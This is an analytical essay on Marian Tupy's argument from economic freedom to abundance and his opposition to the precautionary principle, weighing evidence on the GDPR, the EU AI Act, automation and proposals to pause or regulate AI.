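# Marian Tupy's case against the precautionary principle and heavy AI regulation

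## Tupy, superabundance and the precautionary principle

Marian Tupy is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and the founder and editor of HumanProgress.org, a website that collects evidence of long-run improvement in living conditions. He argues that people grow richer when they are free to try new things, and that heavy regulation holds them back. The precautionary principle, in its broadest form, holds that a possible serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. The two views conflict when a technology is new and its dangers are uncertain, as is now the case with artificial intelligence.

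Tupy trained in international relations and has a first degree from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and a doctorate from St Andrews, according to the Cato Institute's profile, *Marian L. Tupy*. He has co-written two books for general readers: *Ten Global Trends Every Smart Person Should Know* (2020), with the science journalist Ronald Bailey, and *Superabundance* (2022), with the economist Gale Pooley. Human Progress also publishes a newsletter called Doomslayer and a podcast, which Tupy still hosted in the summer of 2026. Much of this work responds to a problem Tupy sees in news coverage. He told The Bill Walton Show (2023), borrowing the point from the psychologist Steven Pinker, that journalists report things that happen and so miss improvements of a quarter or half of a percent a year.

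### Measuring abundance in hours of work

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland and a Cato senior fellow, thought population growth makes raw materials more abundant and cheaper, because high prices push people to find substitutes and better methods. If the supply were fixed, a growing population should instead make them scarcer and more expensive. In 1980 Simon made a bet with the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's allies on the price of five metals. They staked $200 worth of each, and Simon would pay if the metals were more expensive ten years later. Tupy recounts in *Superabundance Unbound* that Ehrlich's side lost and sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

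Five metals over one decade prove little, and Simon may have been lucky in his dates. Tupy and Pooley track 50 commodities, from fuels and metals to food, and they price them in hours of work instead of money. The *time price* of a good is its money price divided by hourly income:

time price = money price ÷ hourly income

If a good costs $10 and a worker earns $5 an hour, the worker needs two hours to pay for it. Some years later, the good costs $12 and the worker earns $12 an hour. The price has risen by a fifth, but the worker now needs only one hour to pay for it. Two hours of work buy two of the good instead of one, so in Tupy and Pooley's terms its abundance to that worker has doubled. The calculation needs no inflation adjustment because each price is compared with a wage from the same year.

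Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) applies this calculation to the whole basket. Between 1980 and 2025, time prices fell by an average of 70.9 percent. What took an hour to earn in 1980 took less than 18 minutes in 2025, so an hour's work bought 3.44 times as much. Meanwhile, world population grew from 4.44 billion to 8.21 billion, a factor of 1.85. Multiplying the two factors, with 1980 set at 100, gives an index of 636.4 for 2025. Tupy and Pooley call this pattern, in which resources become more abundant faster than the population grows, *superabundance*.

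Each person's command over commodities rose 3.44-fold, while the total for everyone together rose more than sixfold. Tupy and Pooley confuse the two in their conclusion, where they describe the larger figure as a gain "per capita". The definition is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Since the total is population multiplied by personal abundance, it outpaces population whenever personal abundance rises at all. A stricter test would require personal abundance to grow faster than population, and it has done so since 1980, rising 244 percent while population rose 85 percent.

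The index has not risen steadily. It peaked at 700.8 in 2020, and 23 of the 50 commodities became less abundant in 2025. The index shows that basic commodities have become much cheaper relative to pay. It excludes clean air and a stable climate because people don't buy them as commodities.

Tupy attributes the gain to people who are free to have ideas and test them in markets. The summary of Superabundance on the book's website therefore ends by warning against three mistakes: letting the population collapse, curbing free speech, and burdening markets with "overregulation and undue restrictions". The third warning puts him at odds with the precautionary principle.

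### Rio and Wingspread

People often sum up precaution as "better safe than sorry", and asbestos shows why the idea appeals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that people often disregarded a substance's danger because there was no scientific proof that it caused disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. It has been difficult to turn that lesson into a rule. The OECD acknowledges in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* that no definition is universally accepted. Two texts illustrate most of the range of definitions.

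Governments adopted the first, which is the weak version of the principle, at the United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They declared that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not oblige a government to ban anything. The measures must be worth their cost, and the declaration leaves open who must prove what. LSE's *Risky Business* quotes the declaration but criticises its wording, because full scientific certainty never exists and the principle can therefore appear to be relevant always and everywhere.

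The second text came out of a January 1998 meeting at the Wingspread Conference Center in Wisconsin. Its opening sentence resembles Rio's, but it covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and doesn't mention cost. The text then adds a requirement that the Rio passage lacks. Reason's *Precautionary Principle*, a post at the libertarian magazine for which Bailey writes, quotes it as saying that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", should carry the burden of proof. This addition gives the principle its strong form, in which the innovator must prove safety before going ahead.

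When evidence about a product's safety is inconclusive, the product can be sold if the regulator must prove harm, but not if the maker must prove safety. The Rio Declaration falls between these rules, since a regulator needs a credible threat and a sensible measure to act, but not conclusive proof. Evidence about new technology is nearly always inconclusive, so the choice of who bears the burden of proof will often decide the outcome before anyone has looked at the data.

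Precautionary rules also differ in how much the maker has to prove and which activities they cover. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) demand "scientific near-certainty" about safety, which is about as strict a standard as a rule can set. But they apply it only where the suspected harm is severe and falls on the public at large, as with a global threat to health or the environment. The objection that such a rule would have kept the toaster off the market doesn't answer their argument, because a toaster doesn't threaten harm on that scale.

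### Permissionless innovation

The opposite default is called *permissionless innovation*. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute who earlier worked at Cato. His *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published on the Technology Liberation Front policy blog, defines it as the idea that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default". Thierer often says that precaution treats an innovation as guilty until proven innocent, and he would reverse that presumption. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* (2025), he called precaution the "mother, may I" approach.

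Much existing law still applies under this default. Thierer lists injury lawsuits, contract law, consumer protection and the power of agencies to order recalls. These remedies apply after harm has occurred, whereas prior approval means satisfying an authority before building or releasing something. He prefers the remedies because people learn by trial and error and nobody can list a new product's faults in advance. He argues that a regulator who screens everything beforehand will stop some harmless things and still miss harms that no one thought of.

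Reason's post attacks the Wingspread text on similar grounds, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1960 that a society which attempted only what it could fully predict would stop learning. A strong precautionary rule permits "only trials without errors", in the post's words. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has likewise warned of a "paralysing effect", as the OECD notes. This objection is strong against a strong rule applied to everything, but much weaker against Rio, under which most trials can go ahead. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, distinguish several readings of the principle, examine examples of regulation, and conclude that precaution does not necessarily curtail innovation.

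Thierer makes exceptions of his own. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (February 2022), he allowed a light form of precaution where a threat is tangible, immediate, irreversible *and* catastrophic. Because a threat must meet all four conditions, this test excludes nearly everything, including slow harms such as those from asbestos. By May he had added harms that are highly probable or that threaten life and limb, and had joined the items with "or". Read literally, the new test would cover many ordinary products, such as a new medicine or a new car. He clearly does not intend that, since he goes on to say that the vast majority of AI technologies fall outside it. His firmest example of a technology that deserves precaution is autonomous weapons.

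### One product under three rules

Suppose a company develops a spray that keeps cut fruit fresh for a month. One laboratory has found kidney damage in mice at high doses. Nobody knows whether the traces left on a slice of apple would hurt a person.

Under the Wingspread rule, the company has to show that the spray would not harm people. It pays for the trials, and it cannot sell the spray if the results are ambiguous. A regulator who follows Rio can also act before harm is proven, but has to choose a measure worth its cost, such as a limit on the dose, a label and further tests while sales continue, or a temporary ban if the mouse results look bad enough. Under Thierer's default, the company starts selling at once. Customers who fall ill can sue, and an agency can order the spray off the market, but only after somebody notices the illness and traces it to the fruit.

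If the mouse study had settled whether the spray is harmful, all three rules would lead to much the same decision. Because it did not, they lead to different decisions and risk different mistakes. If the spray is harmless, the strong rule lets fruit rot needlessly for years. Thierer calls such losses unseen costs, since no one files a complaint about a product that never existed. If the spray is harmful, some customers lose their kidneys under the permissionless default, and a court can compensate them but cannot undo the damage.

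### What Tupy has said about the principle

Tupy's position is closer to Thierer's than to either text, though he uses other words. The main text of *Superabundance Unbound*, a long paper he wrote alone, never mentions the precautionary principle. Human Progress' *Why We Distrust Technology*, an essay that first appeared in the magazine Quillette in April 2025, doesn't mention it either. In that essay, Tupy argues that evolution has left people distrustful of invention and reflexively inclined toward rules and restraint. People close to him, such as Thierer, do criticize the principle by name.

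Tupy is on record as opposing the requirement of permission. He borrows the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey's phrase that people must be free to "have a go", and uses the printing press to show what happens when they are not. Gutenberg perfected the press in the mid-fifteenth century. By Tupy's account, Ibrahim Müteferrika got permission to open one in Constantinople only in 1727, and had to close it in 1742 because the society around him put scribes' jobs ahead of cheap books.

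That rule required permission, but it was hardly precautionary, because the scribes' protectors feared competition. A reader can think they were wrong and still want drug companies to test their pills. To extend his argument from the printing press to safety regulation, Tupy needs the further premise that safety rules also do more harm by blocking useful things than good by blocking dangerous ones. Thierer explicitly defends a similar premise. Tupy comes closest to it on nuclear power, which he considers very safe. He says most countries refuse to expand it partly because of highly publicised accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima.

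Tupy accepts some regulation. In *Superabundance Unbound* he contrasts "onerous regulatory burdens" with "sensible regulation" and lists the latter among the conditions under which people use their talents, but he does not say where the line between them falls. He also told The New York Times by email that there was "something to" a carbon tax, though he disliked the idea of poor countries paying tariffs because they could not afford such a tax. A carbon tax fits his position fairly well, because the government puts a price on the harm but leaves the decision to the emitter, and nobody needs approval before building.

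## How Tupy argues from freedom to abundance

Tupy set out his full argument in the 2023 interview on The Bill Walton Show. People have always had ideas for improving their lives, but for most of history they needed a ruler's consent to carry them out. In the eighteenth century, rulers in western Europe and North America lost much of that power, and incomes began to grow far faster than before. Tupy concludes that the freedom to act without permission caused the growth, and that a bureaucracy could end the growth by taking that freedom away.

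### From royal permission to equal rights

To show how the old order worked, Tupy tells a story about an inventor who brings a Roman emperor a glass that doesn't break. The emperor asks whether he has told anyone else. When the inventor says no, the emperor has him executed, because unbreakable glass would compete with vessels of precious metal. Like the protectors of the Ottoman scribes, the emperor fears competition, not any danger from the invention. Tupy takes the story from Roman literature and qualifies it with "apparently", so it illustrates an attitude but can't show how often rulers stopped inventors.

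By Tupy's account, this changed when ideas of equal dignity and equality before the law spread in the eighteenth century. A growing middle class demanded rights for itself, and women and minorities won them later. Merchants no longer had to petition the king before importing or exporting. People had always owned houses, grain and land, he says, but rulers often took them, and only recently could ordinary owners count on the police and the courts to protect their property. This freedom depends on a state that does some things well. Tupy contrasts the "inclusive" institutions of South Korea with the "extractive" ones of North Korea, terms that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made popular.

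China and Singapore look like counterexamples to Tupy's argument, since both grew rich quickly without much political freedom. Tupy answers that free countries produce most of the world's inventions and that unfree ones can import or copy them. Singapore is richer than the United States, he says, but it isn't where new technology comes from. The answer is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because he can say that any unfree country that grows is using inventions from elsewhere. To test it he would have to count inventions by country, which he doesn't do in the interview.

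In *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, a Capitalisn't podcast interview about his book *How Progress Ends*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey says he thinks China grew after the late 1970s largely because provincial governors could experiment. He links its recent slowdown to the return of power to Beijing. That fits Tupy's view well, but Frey's account of Britain fits it less well, because the obstacle there was the craft guilds, which controlled production in their own towns. Over some landowners' objections, Parliament authorised turnpike roads, which weakened the guilds by letting outside competitors reach each town. The state later moved against the guilds directly. If Frey is right, inventors needed protection from private rivals as well as from kings, and it took an assertive government to provide it.

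### Half a percentage point over fifty years

Tupy's growth figures come, he says, from research at the Bank of England. Before 1750 the world economy grew by 0.01 percent a year, so that income per person took 6,000 years to double. Since then it has grown by 1.5 percent a year and doubled every 50 years. The exact doubling time at a growth rate *g* is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

which gives about 6,900 years for the first rate and 47 for the second. His rounding does no harm to the point.

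He also says that average income has risen from $2 a day to $35 in 200 years, which requires growth of about 1.4 percent a year, close to his figure of 1.5 percent. But growth of 1.5 percent in every year from 1750 to 2023 would have multiplied income by 58, far more than the 17 or 18 times in his income figures. Growth must have been well below 1.5 percent for the first several decades, so the take-off was more gradual than a single date suggests.

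Tupy told Walton that even 2 percent growth, which Americans consider low, is extraordinary by historical standards. Because growth compounds, small differences in the rate become large differences in income. In the table, two economies start at an income of 100, and one grows at 2 percent while the other grows at 1.5 percent.

| Years | Income at 2% | Income at 1.5% | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
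| 10 | 122 | 116 | 5% |
| 50 | 269 | 211 | 22% |
| 100 | 724 | 443 | 39% |

An economy that grows half a percentage point more slowly each year is about 22 percent poorer after 50 years, although no one would have noticed the difference in any single year. This example illustrates compounding and is not an estimate of what regulation costs. Nobody has shown that regulation slows growth by that much.

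A delay reduces income much less than a permanently lower growth rate does. If a rule made every new product arrive one year late but stopped none of them, income would follow the 2 percent growth path a year behind, so it would be about 2 percent lower than otherwise in both year 5 and year 50. To cause the losses in the table, regulation has to hold growth down year after year, for instance by preventing inventions that other people would have built on. Tupy therefore has a stronger case against rules that stop people from trying new things than against rules that only delay them.

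### Why restriction returns

Tupy doesn't think progress will continue automatically. "I'm not predicting that things need to work out," he told Walton, and listed three ways they could go wrong: a massive war, a pandemic worse than the last one, and a bureaucracy that kills "the golden goose" of capitalism. He has two explanations for why people who benefit from freedom might restrict it again.

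In the interview, Tupy gives an evolutionary reason why people think the world is worse than it is. An early human who ran from a rustling bush when there was no lion lost a little energy, while one who stayed when there was a lion left no descendants. Natural selection therefore favoured people who were quick to take alarm. News outlets compete for the attention of these easily alarmed people, and Tupy cites a study in which each extra negative word in a headline raised the click-through rate by 2.5 percent. He applied the idea to rules and restraint in his later Quillette essay.

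The story of the bush explains why people may exaggerate dangers, but not whether a particular danger is real. It also contains a good argument for precaution, since running away was the right policy when a false alarm did little harm and missing a lion could be fatal. Tupy has to show that false alarms now do serious harm and that mistakes are survivable. That is probably true for most consumer products, though people who fear a catastrophe from AI deny that it is true for the most powerful systems.

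His other explanation comes from public choice theory, which the economist James Buchanan and his collaborators developed. They ask why economists who assume that company owners are self-interested should assume otherwise about people in government. If officials on average seek larger budgets and more power, the bureaucracy will grow without anyone planning it. Walton compared asking a regulator for permission to asking a king, and Tupy agreed that the worry was justified. He called government workers in Washington a "new aristocracy" that answers to no one, and wants their power substantially reduced.

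Politicians and companies also act in their own interest. Tupy says in the same interview that politicians give the median voter whatever the median voter wants, which suggests that some restrictions exist because the public asked for them. Frey warns in Capitalisn’t that an established firm is likely to capture any barrier that slows technology and keep it in place for a long time. This is a further reason to distrust new rules, but also a reason to want a government that can stand up to established firms. Luigi Zingales, one of the podcast's hosts, gives examples from Frey's book: an American antitrust settlement with AT&T helped spread the transistor, and antitrust pressure led IBM to stop bundling its software with its hardware.

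Walton then asked whether anyone could prove that self-interested bureaucrats had reduced growth, and by how much. Tupy said there were plenty of studies but that he couldn't name one. He suggested searching for work on the size of the state and growth, and recommended the *Economic Freedom of the World* report, which Cato produces with the Fraser Institute. Research on the size of the state doesn't quite answer the question, because how much a government spends doesn't determine how much it restricts inventors, for example by requiring licences.

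### European privacy law and the app market

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, already provided a more direct test. It gives people rights over their personal data and lets authorities fine a company up to 4 percent of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Developers don't generally need approval before they release an app, so the GDPR is a test of how compliance costs affect innovation, not how prior approval does.

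*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to autumn 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter. When the GDPR took effect, that number jumped to 600,000, and about a third of all available apps disappeared within a few quarters. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent, after a correction for delays in detecting them.

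The apps that left had accounted for only about 3 percent of use, so few people can have missed them. The apps that never appeared may matter more. The newer apps' share of use fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as their number. It would have fallen much less if the law had discouraged only bad ideas. Janßen and colleagues infer that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the attempts also roughly halves the successes. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps. If the GDPR caused the decline, this strongly supports Tupy's belief in letting people "have a go".

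That is hard to establish because the researchers had no comparison group. The law covers any app that processes the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer lives. In the following year, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent for developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign of the law's global reach, but the figures would look the same if something else had caused apps to leave worldwide.

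A response from the University of Oxford (2022) identifies Google's first mass removal of outdated apps, which began at about the same time, as a likely cause of the drop. On one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared from Google's store. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store had no comparable drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps before the law and another tenth after it. The Oxford critics accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they think the study probably overstates how many.

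This criticism weakens the figure for departures more than the figure for new apps. By late 2018 the number of new apps had also halved in Apple's store, and Google's clean-up can't explain that. On both platforms the decline began before the law applied. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues suggest, or the app market may have been filling up. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR very probably prevented some useful apps, but nobody knows whether the share was close to half.

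Those losses came with some gain in privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent to 44 percent, although part of this decline had begun earlier. The estimate of consumers' losses doesn't include any value that privacy has for society but that app users don't notice.

### The AI Act and Europe's lag

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to the precautionary principle. It prohibits some uses of AI and places demanding duties on others classed as high-risk. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, points out that most applications will face very few obligations, mainly about transparency. But Meyers also describes two drawbacks. Technology firms have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. And the European Commission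 can add new uses to the high-risk list, so investors may fund a product expecting light regulation and then find that stricter rules apply.

The Act also rules out some experiments altogether. In *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, administrative law professor Nicoletta Rangone gives the example of AI systems that infer students' emotions. These are illegal in EU schools, although people elsewhere have explored piloting them. Tupy's reasoning implies that Europeans will never find out whether such systems would have helped. Supporters of the ban reply that children shouldn't bear the risk of a machine misreading their feelings.

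There is little statistical evidence on the Act. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares patent applications before and after three major European policies. It dates the Act from the Commission's proposal in 2021 and finds that AI patent applications that year were 97.9 percent above their 2016 to 2020 average in the EU and 78.6 percent above it in the United States. However, the comparison relies on that single year, when no company had any duties under the Act. At most, it suggests that the prospect of regulation didn't immediately deter inventors.

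Their result for the GDPR covers a longer period. Patents on computer security and cryptography rose by 22.6 percent in the EU and by 47.4 percent in the United States. Patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which they treat as higher in quality, rose more in the EU, by 70.9 percent compared with 44.2 percent. Neither comparison contradicts the study of apps. A privacy law should increase demand for security technology, but it can also discourage developers from releasing games that depend on targeted advertising.

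Politicians often make a broader claim. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that the EU was "late to the race" because its digital rules had held back progress, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) recounts. Europe does lag. Bradford (2024) notes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that European companies make up less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73 percent for American ones. But Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, blames Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and lack of an immigration policy that attracts foreign talent, rather than its digital rules. The timing also counts against Vance's explanation, at least for the GDPR, because Apple, Amazon and Google were giants long before it took effect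 in 2018.

Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, Tomić and Dragičević estimate that strict regulation explains about 2 percent of the gap between European and American spending on research and development, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They attribute 51 percent to fragmented capital markets and 48 percent to the mix of industries (the shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100). But they measure strictness with a general index of product-market regulation, which can't isolate the effect of a privacy law or an AI law.

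Tupy could accept much of Bradford's list. Harsh bankruptcy laws deter people from taking business risks, and a company that faces different rules in each member state has to satisfy many authorities before it can grow. Bradford's evidence therefore weakens the case against Europe's digital laws more than it weakens Tupy's general view that bad rules hold people back. But a single European market also requires common rules written in Brussels.

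### Cleaner air and shared gains

Tupy lists cleaner air and rivers among the improvements he describes to Walton. American cities were smoggy in the 1970s and are much cleaner now. People swim in the Seine, he says, and dolphins live in the Thames, which was once dead. He doesn't mention regulation, but Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972, and both put legal limits on pollution. A factory owner who lets smoke drift over a city saves money while other people breathe it, so competition gives the owner little reason to stop. The kind of bureaucracy Tupy wants to shrink almost certainly produced some of this progress.

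Tupy could reply that growth paid for the clean-up, even if laws required it, because rich countries can afford filters and sewage works. He could also reply that smog was a visible, familiar harm by 1970, so a government could act against it without adopting the precautionary principle. The second reply is better, but it supports only his opposition to acting before harm is proven, not a general hostility to regulators.

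Environmental rules can also change what people invent. Tomić and Dragičević cite earlier research in which carbon pricing shifted patenting from combustion engines to clean technology. In their own data, green patents grew by 20.2 percent in the EU after it announced its Green Deal, a package of climate policies, and by 3.2 percent in the United States. But Europe was already ahead in this field, and large subsidies came with the rules, so regulation alone can't explain the difference.

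Acemoglu and Simon Johnson raise a different objection in their book *Power and Progress*, which the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) discusses at length. They reject the "productivity bandwagon", their term for the assumption that machines which raise output will also raise wages. In their history, early industrial workers shared in the gains only after they organised and forced employers and political elites to give way. Acemoglu and Johnson think this countervailing power has since weakened. They argue that from the 1970s companies increasingly used digital technology to replace or monitor workers, partly because unions and governments put up so little resistance.

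Tupy can cite the long fall in time prices, but those are averages and don't show how the gains were divided. Countervailing power also plays a part in his own history, in which the middle class had to demand its rights from the nobility. He disagrees with Acemoglu and Johnson mainly about what came next. Tupy stresses what people achieved once the state left them alone, while Acemoglu and Johnson stress the unions and laws that made employers share the proceeds.

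Acemoglu and Johnson's objection is compatible with a good deal of freedom to invent. They say that in the United States, a company that buys automation equipment or software pays a fifth of the tax it would pay if it hired people for the same tasks. They want to limit that advantage and tax digital advertising, and neither measure would require inventors to ask permission.

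## What Tupy and Cato say about regulating AI

Tupy's own remarks on AI are mostly about jobs and how readily countries adopt new technology. People around him at Cato, Reason and other free-market organisations make most of the case against regulating AI. They share many of his premises, but their conclusions about AI law are their own.

### Tupy on automation

Tupy chaired a Cato forum on robots in 2017 and wrote about it in *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2017). He argued that farming, factories and computers each destroyed old kinds of work, and that people adapted each time. Farm workers fell from 40 percent of the American labour force in 1900 to 1.5 percent, yet total employment kept growing. But he said robots might be different because they could reduce the need for human thought, whereas earlier machines reduced the need for manual labour. AI "might make even the highest of skills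 obsolete", he wrote. He speculated that people might end up "jobless, pointless, bewildered, lazy and fat", or might keep up by fusing with the machines.

Tupy thought adaptation was more likely. He quoted the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 why people who had seen nothing but improvement should expect deterioration. One possible answer is that the new machines lack the limitation that protected workers in the past, a difference Tupy had just described.

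Two years later, in *What does the history of work tell us about its future?* (2019), he predicted that robots and AI would probably displace tens of millions of factory and service workers in rich countries. He still thought mass unemployment was unlikely there, because birth rates are collapsing, so fewer people will need jobs, and because educated people in fairly open economies will invent new things for displaced workers to do. He was less hopeful about Africa, where the population is growing and, he said, bad state schools and rigid labour markets leave countries poorly prepared.

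The first reason fits badly with *Superabundance*, which treats population collapse as a grave mistake because fewer people have fewer ideas. A shrinking workforce could both prevent unemployment and slow invention, but then low fertility would hardly be good news. AI could also change the theory, because if machines supply some of the ideas, abundance depends less on population size. Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* makes the more cautious point that AI saves engineers time even if it never has an original idea.

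Tupy returned to the subject in 2026 as a visiting scholar at the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank. According to the extracts in *In Conversation with Marian L. Tupy*, he had heard that Australians were keen on AI and Europeans were not, and he asked whether Australia was open enough, "culturally and institutionally", to adopt such technologies. He also suggested freeing 100 square kilometres of the Northern Territory from all federal regulation to see what happened. That suggestion wasn't about AI, but it shows that he would like to settle arguments about rules by letting places try different ones and comparing the results.

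One of Tupy's examples is Colorado, which now lets some apartment buildings have one staircase instead of two. The second staircase is a fire precaution, so Tupy approves of loosening at least one safety rule. The experiment works because a building stays in Colorado and other states can watch what happens to it. But a company in a regulation-free zone could release an AI model to the whole world in a day, and places that had chosen stricter rules would be affected too.

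At the Australian Bureau of Statistics, a questioner mentioned tentative evidence that AI was reducing entry-level jobs for young Americans, and called this "a coming argument" against Tupy's optimism. Tupy agreed. He said work gives people meaning as well as money, then talked about the subsidies that he thinks keep people at home. The questioner had found a weakness in time prices, which leave out anyone without an hourly income. If AI made goods cheaper while putting people out of work, the abundance index could rise even though the unemployed could afford less.

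The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, has since used Tupy's history of work in the debate over AI. In *Don't Panic*, Higgins (2026) begins by pointing out that machines took over most farm work without causing widespread unemployment. The first footnote cites Tupy's *The Ever-Changing Nature of Work*, which Human Progress published in January 2019. Higgins thinks the fears about AI are "probably overblown", and warns that if the United States hinders its AI industry to protect jobs, it may lose its lead across the whole economy.

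The best example in the paper is Detroit. German and Japanese carmakers automated sooner than American ones and took customers from them. The American carmakers' workforce fell from 1 million in 1979 to 770,000 in 1982. They then automated too, and employment eventually returned to about 1 million. But Higgins also reports that American manufacturing as a whole has shrunk from 19.5 million jobs to 12.5 million. Service jobs more than made up for the loss, but AI may now be able to do many of them.

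Higgins also cites the economic historian James Bessen, who found that weavers' wages were flat in the three decades before 1860 and rose substantially in the next three. Higgins attributes the rise to the power loom, which he says factories adopted from about 1860, but American mills had used power looms since the 1810s. With the dates corrected, the example suggests that machines eventually raised weavers' wages, but only after decades.

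### Bailey against a pause

Tupy and Patrick Blumenthal discussed whether to pause AI on a podcast in November 2023. That summer, Ronald Bailey, Tupy's co-author on *Ten Global Trends*, had argued against a pause in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). Bailey was responding to an open letter in which Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

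Bailey first argues that prophets of doom have a poor record. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Ehrlich, who lost the bet with Simon, predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. This record is a good reason to ask doomsayers for evidence, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Some forecasts of disaster fail because people act on them. Governments took the nuclear danger seriously enough to negotiate treaties, and nobody knows how the century would have gone if they hadn't.

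The signatories wanted companies to build powerful AI only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". Bailey's second argument is that nobody can know this in advance. This is a convincing objection to the signatories' standard, for the same reason that it is convincing against the Wingspread rule. It is less convincing against a six-month pause, which would delay progress by about half a year if it ended on time. Opponents can reasonably doubt that it would, since a government that has stopped something can always find reasons not to let it resume.

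Bailey preferred trial and error. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wanted to release weaker systems first and learn from them. He also endorsed the economist Robin Hanson's view that people should wait to design controls until they know more about how AI fails. "Now is not the time to regulate A.I.," Hanson wrote. Hanson's claim was about 2023, and Bailey supported it partly by citing the limits of GPT-4, which could reason about a topic only when prompted.

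Opponents of regulation no longer describe AI as so limited. Ryan Bourne said in his introduction to a Cato Institute podcast episode that frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are improving rapidly. Frazier and Chilson (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening in AI*, grant that AI can complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, though they see this as an opportunity rather than something to wait out. Altman has moved further, backing a call for a slowdown in September 2026 from Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Bailey could say that Altman learned by trial and error, as he was supposed to. But since 2023 people have also learned a good deal about how AI fails, which weakens Hanson's reason for waiting.

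### Relying on existing law

Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, complains that much of the AI debate rests on "a presumption that this technology is inherently dangerous". A colleague quotes her in a Cato essay that proposes an alternative to new AI rules. Courts would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection to AI, without inventing new legal theories, and education would help people protect themselves against deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud. The essayist wants any major new policy to come from Congress, and so welcomes President Trump's decision to rescind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But the essayist criticises Trump's AI Action Plan for its federal spending and for ignoring skilled immigrants.

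Tupy writes that existing laws can handle "much of the possible downside", but doesn't say what should handle the rest. Under permissionless innovation, lawmakers would presumably write a narrow rule against each demonstrated harm. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, but didn't require the makers of image software to get approval before releasing it.

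The essayist favors restraint in regulating AI mainly because the possible gains could be large. Forecasts of what AI will add to American output over a decade range from 1 or 2 percent to 15 percent, and delaying self-driving cars or medical tools could lead to more deaths. The essayist also doubts that regulation would work, because anyone can download open-source models and China will keep developing AI regardless.

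These two arguments are in tension. If AI will advance whatever Western governments do, their rules can't deprive the world of it, though they could give China the lead. When the essayist calls the loss from strangling AI "incalculable", the reasoning also resembles the precautionary principle, because it treats a possible loss of unknown size as grounds for restraint, in this case by the regulator.

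Cato also argues from history. Seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology firms, which Cato attributes partly to 25 years of light regulation. Light regulation probably explains some of this success, but Bradford's list of Europe's other handicaps suggests it explains less than Cato supposes.

Others in Tupy's circle have focused on fears of AI. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called many of the fears inspired by ChatGPT unfounded, and in 2026 Human Progress ran a newsletter essay comparing the fears of AI's critics to H.P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In GIS Reports' *Can AI Make Us Richer?*, Cato's Adam Michel discusses a risk that worries libertarians, that AI will enable more bureaucracy and government control. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has a reason to restrict the state's use of AI in advance.

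### A medical chatbot under both approaches

Tupy would have reason to welcome a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and tells them whether to see a doctor. He told his Australian audiences that health care grows more expensive partly because nurses' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, even if nurses get no more done, and that this will continue "until we get robotic nurses".

Under prior approval, the company must show in a trial that the chatbot is safe before releasing it. Until then, the chatbot can't mislead or help the public. Under Cato's approach, the company can release it immediately. If the company lies about the chatbot's accuracy, it breaks consumer-protection law. If the chatbot tells a man with a heart attack that he has indigestion, his family can sue, but they may have to show that he would otherwise have gone to hospital in time.

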